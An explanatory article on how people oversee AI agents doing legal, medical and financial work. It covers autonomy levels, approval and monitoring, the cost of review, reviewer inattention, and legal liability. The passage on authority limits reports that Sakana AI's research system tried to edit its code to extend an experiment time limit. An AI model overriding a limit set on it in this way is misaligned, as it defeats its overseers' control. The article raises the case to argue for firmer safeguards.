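# Human oversight and autonomous action by AI agents in high-stakes professional work

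## Assistants that answer, agents that act, and where people supervise them

Human oversight of AI means having a person approve, watch or check what an AI system does. Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers now use systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to research, draft and, increasingly, complete whole tasks. Some of these systems only return an answer, while others can send emails, file documents or make payments. Professions, regulators and software companies disagree about how much a system should do without a person's prior approval.

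The disagreement matters most in high-stakes work. Professional work is high-stakes when other people rely on it, a particular person or firm must answer for it, and errors are damaging or hard to undo. A court brief meets all three conditions. The client's case rests on it, the lawyer who signs it answers to the judge for its contents, and nobody can make the other side forget what it has read. The lawyer's private notes on the same cases meet almost none of these conditions, although the intellectual work is similar, because the stakes depend more on how the work is used than on how difficult it is.

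To produce that brief, the lawyer could ask an assistant for authorities (the statutes and past decisions that support her argument), read them, write the brief and file it herself. Or she could give an agent the goal and have it find the authorities, draft the brief and file it through the court's electronic system.

### From a question to a cited answer

The lawyer's assistant is a grounded research assistant, meaning an AI system that answers a question from documents or records, cites them, and leaves any action to the user. Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first fetches relevant documents and the model then writes its answer from them.

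Before anyone asks a question, the provider (the company that builds or sells the system) splits a collection, such as a database of judgments, into passages and indexes them, typically by their words, by a numerical representation of their meaning, or by both. When the lawyer types her question, the software uses the index to find the closest passages and puts them in the model's input with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model then writes the answer and links its claims to the passages. In more elaborate versions, the model reads the first results, runs a narrower search, and repeats this several times before it writes.

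Retrieval lowers the risk of hallucination but does not remove it. A hallucination is a statement or citation by a model that is false, or that its cited source does not support. A model without documents has to produce case names from patterns in its training data, and some of those cases do not exist. Even when a model retrieves documents, the search may miss the controlling decision or return one that a higher court has since overruled. The model may also state a holding more broadly than the judge did and cite the real case for it. This last error is harder to notice than an invented case because the cited case exists, and only someone who reads the judgment will see the problem.

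The citation makes checking possible, but the lawyer still has to do it, and she may skip it when she is short of time. Even so, no brief reaches the court unless she files it, so she has a chance to catch any error the assistant makes before the court sees it.

### From a goal to a filed brief

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and notes that even leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors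 and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used systems. To be included, a system had to, among other things, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, so it could change things as well as read them. It also had to be general-purpose, which excluded agents built only for legal analysis.

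Here an AI agent means an AI system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out through tools that can change things outside the conversation. This definition keeps the requirement that the system can change things but drops the requirement that it be general purpose, since a narrow legal agent can do a client as much harm as a broad one. A research tool that runs twenty searches under its own direction and then writes a memo could be an agent under Anthropic's wording, but it counts as an assistant here.

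Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe an agent as a language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and the action layer executes them. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that searches a database, edits a file, or submits a form. At each turn, the model requests a tool and specifies its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks the next step, and the process repeats until the task is complete or something stops it.

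For the brief, the goal might be to oppose a motion to dismiss by Friday. The model might plan to read the motion, search for authorities, draft the brief, check the court's formatting rules and file. If the search finds nothing useful on the second argument, the model may drop that argument or recast it to fit the cases it did find. Either choice is a legal judgement that the lawyer has not made. Passi and Singh make the general point that users of agents delegate discretion as well as action. An early mistake also affects more of the work than it would with an assistant. If the model misreads the motion at the first step, the search, the draft and the filing will all rest on that misreading, and no person will review the work between steps unless someone has arranged it.

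Authority to act is what a system may do without asking, such as send, file, pay, prescribe or delete. It differs from ability, since an agent with a lawyer's login to the court system can file documents, but the firm may still require her consent each time. Providers and deployers (the firms or professionals that put the system to work) set this authority between them, often in a settings menu. Staufer and colleagues found that actions in HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, require approval by default, though agents that start automatically when data changes can run without it.

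Some limits on an agent's authority are firmer than others. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive. By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that can make changes, possibly destructive ones. But all these labels are hints, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), a post about them, so a tool labelled read-only might still write. Written instructions and software limits can fail too. Passi and Singh report that Sakana AI, a software company, set a time limit on experiments when testing a system for automating research. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A firm that wants to be sure its agent will not file a brief does better to withhold the login than to tell the agent not to use it.

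### Two things that "autonomy" mixes

People call a system autonomous either because it takes many steps without a person or because its steps change something in the outside world. These two properties are easy to treat as one because the agent that files the brief has both.

A system can easily be high on one measure and low on the other. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a chart-search tool at Duke University's health system. Scout is high on the first measure because it works through a patient's record in many steps, but low on the second because it returns only a cited answer. A program that wires a client's deposit at a single command is low on the first and high on the second, since it takes one step with almost no planning but sends the money away.

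Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction, from efficacy, which concerns a system's effect on its environment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separating autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention to act, which depends on the tools a system has. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is a system that can use only a calculator and runs all day in the background without supervision. A system with many tools that stops for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

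The two properties raise different problems for oversight. The number of unsupervised steps determines how much there is to check and how far an early error can spread. The outside effect determines whether an error can hurt anyone before a person can check it. A tool that only reads can still contribute to harm, for example if a doctor acts on a chart summary that leaves out an allergy. But in that case the harm depends on the doctor's decision, and she has the patient's record and the training to question the summary.

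### Five levels, by the role of the user

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and to the levels of driving automation that carmakers use. Feng and colleagues adapt the idea to agents by holding the model, the tools and the request constant and varying only the user's role. The same method can be applied to the brief.

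| Level and user's role | Who does what | The brief at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the system helps when called on | The lawyer runs the matter, asks for authorities on one point, then writes and files |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and do the work; the user can take over at any time | The agent summarises cases while the lawyer drafts, and she rewrites its passages directly |
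| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences; the user steers through comments | The agent drafts, asks which of two arguments she prefers, and revises |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles or consequential actions | The agent presents a finished brief and waits for her consent to file |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | The agent files, and she can read the log or shut it down |

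Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can run at level 1 or 2 if its developer chooses, and a weak one can run at level 5 on a simple, well-defined task. They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes, expert work, where inaccurate actions can do serious harm and a lack of user involvement can raise questions of accountability and legal consequences. They recommend level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They allow that a level 5 agent might sometimes outperform a supervised one, for instance when the material is so complex that the user's interventions introduce errors. The essay reasons about design and does not compare outcomes across the levels, so a law firm could not use it to estimate how many bad filings level 1 would prevent or how many hours it would take.

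The scale also measures only the user's role, although "autonomy" can refer to what the agent is able to do as well. The essay's running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and even at level 5 the agent's work ends in a document for the user to read. If the task were a court filing instead, level 5 would be far more serious, though the user's role would be the same. A level is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows which tools the agent has.

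The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be small. Feng and colleagues concede that if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result, the agent's risks resemble those of an agent that needs no approval. They leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests and how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

Users may also struggle with the categories. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a survey of software developers. Participants found the five roles difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot interviews involved only three people, so this is more a caution about wording than evidence against the framework. A single product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues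 note that one chat window in ChatGPT Agent ranges from question-and-answer at level 1 to web actions at level 4, and users may not anticipate which requests will trigger a real transaction.

### Approval, monitoring and review

Approval before action, often called "human in the loop", requires a person to accept a proposed step before it takes effect. Monitoring, or "human on the loop", lets the system act while a person watches and can stop it. In review after the fact, a person checks the finished work or a record of the system's actions.

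These kinds of supervision differ in practice when the person does nothing. Suppose the lawyer is called into a hearing. If the agent needs her approval to file the brief, the brief waits and may miss its deadline. If she is monitoring the agent, it files the brief whether or not she is watching. If she reviews its work afterward, she reads the brief when it is already on the docket.

People can supervise an agent through approval, monitoring or review, each at a different stage of its work. They can approve the plan, individual tool calls before they run, or the last step before something leaves the firm. The choice matters because a lawyer who approves the plan "search, draft, file" is approving a brief before it has been written. Monitoring covers the tool calls between the plan and the result. Review starts with the result and works backwards through the log.

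Passi and Singh divide oversight differently, into steering before the run, real-time monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. The user sets approval points while steering and responds to them while monitoring. This is a sensible account of when the user has work to do, but "monitoring" then covers both steps that wait for her approval and steps that go ahead without it. When the step is a filing or a payment, that difference is large enough to need separate terms.

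Approving an action also differs from checking a piece of work. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figures are self-reported and come from an unrepresentative sample of developers, but the distinction also applies to lawyers. A lawyer can read every line of a draft brief without learning that the agent uploaded her client's confidential papers to an outside search service while preparing it, because the brief would not show the upload.

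Monitoring requires the most attention from the person supervising. Passi and Singh list four requirements for it: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and intervening in time. A stop button provides some control, but it is of little use to a lawyer who cannot tell from a scrolling list of tool calls that the agent has been citing the wrong state's law.

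Reviewing an agent's work afterward removes the time pressure but leaves a great deal to read. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking only the answer is quicker, but an agent can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable method, as happened in the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork.

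Review after the fact also works only when mistakes can still be corrected. A lawyer who finds a misquoted case in her firm's internal research file can fix it without harming anyone, but if the misquote is in a brief she has already filed, she has to tell the court.

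## When human review is worth its cost

Requiring human approval before an agent acts can prevent irreversible errors, but reviewers' time costs money, so a firm has to decide which actions justify a check. Economists and engineers usually approach this by comparing expected costs, meaning each cost multiplied by its probability.

### The break-even loss

The comparison uses four quantities: p is the probability that an action is wrong, d is the detection rate (the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches), L is the avoidable loss (the amount saved when a review stops an error), and c is the cost of one review.

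Without review, the expected loss on each action is p × L. With review, the firm pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, because some errors get past the reviewer. The difference between the two is p × d × L − c, so review pays when

p × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the break-even loss, c ÷ (p × d). Review is worth its cost for any action where more than that amount is at stake.

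If the reviewer catches every error, the rule simplifies to checking whenever p exceeds c ÷ L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and traces it to work from 1977. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for deciding which machine readings of invoices and bank statements a person should check.

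In an invented example, an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $30. Review is then worth its cost when an error would cost more than $30 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $2,140. Reviewing a $40,000 payment prevents $560 of expected loss for $30. Reviewing a filing whose errors would cost $200 to fix prevents only $2.80 of expected loss for the same $30.

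Now suppose the agent improves until only 0.1% of its actions are wrong, and the reviewer, who rarely sees an error, catches just 30% of them. The break-even loss rises to $100,000.

| Error probability | Detection rate | Break-even loss | Expected loss prevented on a $40,000 payment | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | about $2,140 | $560 | $240 |
| 0.1% | 70% | about $42,900 | $28 | $12 |
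| 0.1% | 30% | $100,000 | $12 | $28 |

Most of the rise comes from the better agent. Once errors are that rare, the $40,000 payment is just too small to justify a $30 review, even with an attentive reviewer. The client is also much safer, because the loss that gets past review drops from $240 to $28.

A firm can also choose how thorough a review to buy. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as effort that catches the obvious errors first and then requires more demanding methods, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert. Suppose a $150 review would catch 95% of the errors in the first example. On the $40,000 payment, the extra $120 prevents a further $200 of expected loss, so the $150 review is worth buying. On a $5,000 payment, the extra $120 prevents only $25 of expected loss, so the $30 check is the better choice.

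### What oversight costs in a bank

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of an agent performing a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for another 20 to 25%.

These are shares of variable costs only. McKinsey counts cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent as fixed costs, so oversight must be a smaller share of total costs. McKinsey also does not explain how it reached the estimate or how many banks it covers, and the estimate is not a sound basis for judging costs at a law firm or a hospital.

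An agent can be economic even when oversight makes up a large share of its cost. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, two to four teams of people provide oversight, and the total cost per customer can still fall from about $50–150 to about $10–30. For the related task of customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of runs, so even a heavily supervised agent may complete most of its runs without a reviewer. The estimate does not include how many errors those experts catch or what the errors would have cost.

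### Errors over many steps

So far p has referred to a single action, but an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a job are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 69 steps, it falls below one half.

This changes which checks are worth paying for. Using the $30 review that catches 70% of errors to check a single step of this agent's work pays only if an error there would cost more than about $4,290. Checking the finished job, which has a 40% chance of containing an error, pays if an error would cost more than about $110. But a $30 review of all 50 steps will probably catch less than 70% of the errors.

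Real agents do not fail as independently as the calculation assumes. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skipped some intermediate checks on the chains. The researchers also think that a model able to handle the early tasks in a chain tends to manage the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. Its alternative is that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.

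If an agent becomes safer as a job goes on, a firm could concentrate human review at the beginning. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays. He later concluded that the risk falls as the task continues. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show which is true. If some tasks are harder than others, the agent will fail many of the hard ones early, and the risk will appear to decline even if it is constant within every task. These success rates therefore give a firm no good reason to relax supervision halfway through a job.

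### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The drop in detection from 70% to 30% was an assumption, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave a reason to expect something like it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She examined industrial plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and an operator watched for faults, and argued that automation left people with a job they were badly placed to do.

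Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Skill then fades, because people retain knowledge by using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. Even a well-practised operator has no sound basis for judging a computer's decisions if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

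Some of this doesn't apply to professional work. A lawyer approving filings handles separate documents rather than watching a dial, and she must respond to each request. But plants also tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" can become just as automatic. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes the same point about agents, whose users may keep approving actions while paying only superficial attention to the details.

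The argument about skill applies more directly, because a junior lawyer who has only approved an agent's research may not recognize when an authority is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says, "Oversight degrades the overseer." Whether review is Bainbridge's "impossible task" depends on the work. A lawyer can open a cited case and judge whether it supports the argument, but an accountant cannot recheck an agent's comparison of 10,000 transactions by eye.

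If Bainbridge is right, the share of errors a reviewer catches (d) depends partly on the agent's error rate (p). Improving the agent would then reduce the value of review for two reasons, because there would be fewer errors to catch and the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them. A later section covers experiments on how far detection falls in practice.

Some of the fall may be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the harm from a missed error. In its example, the formulas imply that the reviewer should catch 90% of errors when 8.5% of drafts are defective and half when 1.7% are, and should stop checking below about 0.85%. Over that range, a better AI saves time without reducing the number of missed errors. But a reviewer who thinks the AI is more reliable than it is will check too quickly, and the time she saves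 will be worth less than the harm from the additional errors she misses.

Bainbridge's remedies cost money. She suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift or practice on a simulator, and she thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. A law firm could have associates do some research without the agent, which raises c to protect d. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a more drastic response from economic theory, which is to leave the decision with people even if the AI is the better predictor. An employer may do better this way because people put less effort into finding relevant information when an AI usually decides.

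### A good agent or an inattentive reviewer

Firms rarely know p or d in advance. Their records show the share of actions in which a reviewer caught an error, which is p × d. A firm can use that product to judge whether a review is worth its cost, but not to decide what to do if it isn't. Suppose a reviewer stops one bad payment in every thousand. The agent may have made one error, which she caught, or twenty, of which she missed nineteen. In the first case the firm could consider dropping the review for smaller payments, but in the second it needs a better review.

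Someone has to re-examine a sample of the actions reviewers approved to tell these cases apart. Lonkar recommends separately recording the errors reviewers correct, the errors they accept and the correct outputs they change. A firm could also plant known errors, but only sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would teach operators to distrust it.

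Showing that an agent no longer needs review takes many audits. Lijo points out that to be 95% confident that an error rate is below some threshold, a firm needs a run of error-free audits whose length is about three divided by that threshold. For the $40,000 payment, with a $30 review that catches 70% of errors, the threshold is about 0.11%, which means roughly 2,800 audits. A bank might make that many such payments in a week, but a small law firm might not make them in a decade, so it would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere or keep reviewing.

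### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they block correct actions. If an agent errs on 0.1% of payments, and a reviewer catches 30% of the bad payments but wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones, then in every 10,000 payments she will stop about three bad ones and about 100 good ones.

Delay also adds to the cost of review, because it can cause missed deadlines and because time spent on one document holds up the others in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this extra waiting in the cost of review. On that approach, a $30 check is more expensive in a busy office than in a quiet one.

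Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses. A firm that sends a thousand payments can treat one lost $40,000 deposit as a cost of doing business, but the client who loses the deposit may lose the house she was buying. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not bring the money back. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that in current systems a restored agent can even repeat completed actions, including payments.

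The firm and the client may also value L differently. If the firm expects to bear only $2,000 of a $40,000 loss, the review in the first example is worth $28 to the firm. The review costs $30, so the firm has a financial reason to skip it, even though it would prevent $560 of expected loss overall. The next section covers who legally bears such losses.

Errors often share a cause, too. An agent that misreads one court's filing rules may make the same $200 mistake in every filing there, and a hundred of these cost $20,000. Reviewing every filing would still be too expensive, but reviewing a random 5% would cost an average of $1.50 per filing. If each review independently has a 70% chance of catching the mistake, the firm would find it within a hundred filings about 97% of the time. Sampling works well for small, repeated errors that someone can still correct, but it offers little protection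 against a single large payment to the wrong account.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a conceptual model. When actions are alike and errors stay contained, a firm should review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the review cost, and none otherwise. When errors spread through later unreviewed actions, partial review can be best. In one illustration, where harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when actions differ and reviewers' time is limited, reviewers should start with the cases that have the largest expected saving rather than a random sample.

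### Review as something owed to the client

Another objection is that review serves purposes that error rates don't measure. A client who hires a lawyer may be entitled to the lawyer's judgement, and a patient may want a doctor to have considered her case, even if an agent would have reached the same answer. A person should also be able to explain the decision and answer for it when something goes wrong. On this view, review can be owed even when p is close to zero. In a letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that oversight should depend on risk, but accepts that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

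But a signature without scrutiny serves neither purpose. If a lawyer approves a brief without reading it, the client receives no human judgement, and the lawyer cannot explain choices she never considered. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's (2022) argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps.

The reply is convincing about judgement but goes too far on accountability. Even when a lawyer signs a brief without reading it, her signature identifies her as the person who must answer for it, which gives her a reason to read the next one. Still, neither judgement nor accountability requires a person to approve every step. A client has a strong claim to a lawyer's judgement when the agent proposes to drop the second argument from her brief, but a very weak one when it corrects the margins. A firm that takes this claim seriously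 would send its lawyers fewer approval requests and give them enough time to consider each one, even where the expected saving is less than the cost.

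## Who is liable in law when AI errs in professional work

How much review a firm has reason to pay for depends partly on how much of a client's loss the law makes it bear. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue an AI agent, fine it or collect damages from it. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists four parties that might be liable: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that turned it into a product, the business that gave it credentials and a task, and the employee who set it running. An injured client needs a valid legal claim against at least one of them. The main types of claim all predate AI agents, and none fits them perfectly.

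In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

### What the deploying firm answers for

Liability is easier to determine when an AI agent makes a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can bind its user to a contract even if no human reviewed it. If a law firm's AI agent orders a $5,000 transcript, the firm probably has to pay for it.

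If a junior lawyer carelessly misses a filing deadline, her firm is liable even if it trained and supervised her well. This is called vicarious liability, and it works by attributing an employee's negligence to the employer. Software owes no legal duties, so it cannot be negligent, and an AI agent that misses the same deadline leaves no negligence to attribute to the firm. The client may instead have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the agent.

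Her strongest argument probably rests on her contract with the firm. The firm promised competent service, and a court could hold it to that promise regardless of who or what did the work. Dickinson Wright sums up the case law as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", but that summary is more reliable for contract claims than for accidents.

Blomfield, a solicitor writing in Barrister Magazine, expects courts to close the gap by extending vicarious liability. They would treat AI output used in commercial decisions as the deploying firm's own unless a person had substantively verified it. He believes recent rulings are moving towards holding firms responsible for systems that imitate professional advice, but he does not name the rulings, so his view is better read as a forecast.

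Vendors can also become liable for what they do on a deployer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. In that ruling, the court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

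### Professional negligence

A client who sues a professional for negligence has to prove that the professional owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession, and thereby caused her a loss. The duty is rarely disputed when the client hired the professional. The standard is less certain, because courts usually determine it from what competent practitioners do, and lawyers and doctors have no settled practice yet for supervising AI agents.

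A well-known American test for negligence resembles the break-even rule for reviews. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that test, skipping the $30 review is negligent for the $40,000 payment in the earlier example, but not for the $200 filing. Because the loss includes the part that falls on the client, a firm that expects courts to apply the test has a reason to pay for reviews that its own share of the loss would not justify. However, courts seldom do the arithmetic, and in professional cases they rely more on expert evidence about normal practice.

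Causation may be a bigger obstacle. The client has to show that, more likely than not, proper care would have prevented her loss. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, a $30 review would catch 30% of those errors, and the payment is $200,000. The review would prevent $60 of expected loss, so skipping it is negligent under Hand's test. But if the payment goes to the wrong account, the firm can argue that its reviewer would probably have missed the error.

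The client can respond that a competent firm would have bought a more thorough review, or that this particular error was easy to spot. Some courts also compensate people for a lost chance of a better outcome. But the less effective reviewers generally are, the harder it is to prove that skipping a review caused any damage. If the agent harmed her case in a lawsuit, the client also has to show that she would otherwise have won it or settled it on better terms.

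### Negligent misstatement and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

People can also claim for losses they suffer by relying on careless information. English courts consider whether the defendant assumed responsibility for the statement and whether the claimant reasonably relied on it. They also consider whether the loss was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether imposing a duty would be fair.

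Blomfield applies these tests to a company whose legal team asks an AI platform about the risks of a deal. The platform wrongly concludes that the deal does not need a particular regulatory approval, the deal goes ahead, and losses follow. The company relied on the answer, but no person made the statement or assumed responsibility for it. The platform's provider will point to its disclaimers, and the company treats the output as an internal resource. Blomfield thinks a provider that designed its output to read like legal advice may fail in claiming that it sells only a tool, but he accepts that liability here could expose providers to claims without a clear limit.

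The best-known decision on the subject concerned a chatbot's statement about airline fares. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to a chatbot on the site, travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that travellers could not apply after they had flown.

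Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt claimed $880 (Canadian) before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

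Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page.

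Rivers then found every element of negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian name for this claim. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. The chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on it, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, so the answer had caused a loss. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

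The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024) called it low-level and thought the problem "only rather superficially analyzed" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics. Air Canada sent an employee to argue its case, did not explain why it should not be liable, and never produced the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared airline might have won on those terms. Air Canada also did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the case offers almost no guidance on how carefully a firm should build or test one.

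Even so, the central holding is hard to fault. A firm that publishes answers to its customers should be responsible for them even if software wrote them. Sookman (2024) calls the holding an incremental development of the law, which had previously held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance. But Moffatt relied on an answer when buying the tickets. If an AI agent pays the wrong person or files the wrong brief, the client may not have relied on any statement and would then need a different claim.

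### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. She would then not have to show who should have noticed a fault inside a model.

American courts have been slow to apply product liability law to software. According to ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), they have most often treated software as information rather than as a commercial product, but agents blur the distinction because they act as well as inform. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. The proposed AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley).

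The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lists software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

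The directive is much more useful to patients than to the clients of lawyers and banks. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data that they do not use only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim under it. A patient injured by a medical agent's wrong dose could sue the manufacturer under the directive, but a client who lost a lawsuit because an agent dropped her best argument could not. American courts often draw a similar line under the economic loss rule.

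It is also hard to say when an agent is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. An agent that doses patients correctly 99.9% of the time may be safer than the doctors it assists, but it will still injure some patients. Treating every wrong dose as a defect would make manufacturers liable for all of these injuries even if the agent reduces harm overall, while judging the agent only by its average performance could leave injured patients without a claim.

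### Duties that professionals keep

Professionals also owe duties to courts, regulators and licensing boards, even if no client sues. These duties do more than general liability law to keep people involved in an AI agent's work.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the main guidance on AI for American lawyers. It is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Lawyers have to understand the abilities and limits of the tools they use, protect clients' confidences and supervise the people in their firm who use AI. They may not leave tasks that call for professional judgement to a tool alone.

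Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must review AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read the whole set by hand. But before submitting AI-assisted material to a court, a lawyer must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors.

Federal procedure makes this duty hard to avoid. A filing counts as signed by a lawyer if it goes through her electronic account with her authorisation and carries her name in the signature block. Her signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes the legal arguments have support. If she gives an agent standing permission to file through her account, she may therefore sign a brief she has never read and certify an inquiry she has not made. The English High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. According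 to Blomfield, it required a human to independently verify all citations and authorities, but did not forbid AI.

In medicine, licensing rules also limit what a hospital can delegate to an AI agent, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) quotes James Hennessy, a lawyer at Reed Smith, who says the rules still require licensed professionals to provide medical services. An agent can schedule appointments without a medical licence, but if it diagnoses and prescribes on its own, it is doing work that the law generally reserves for licensed people.

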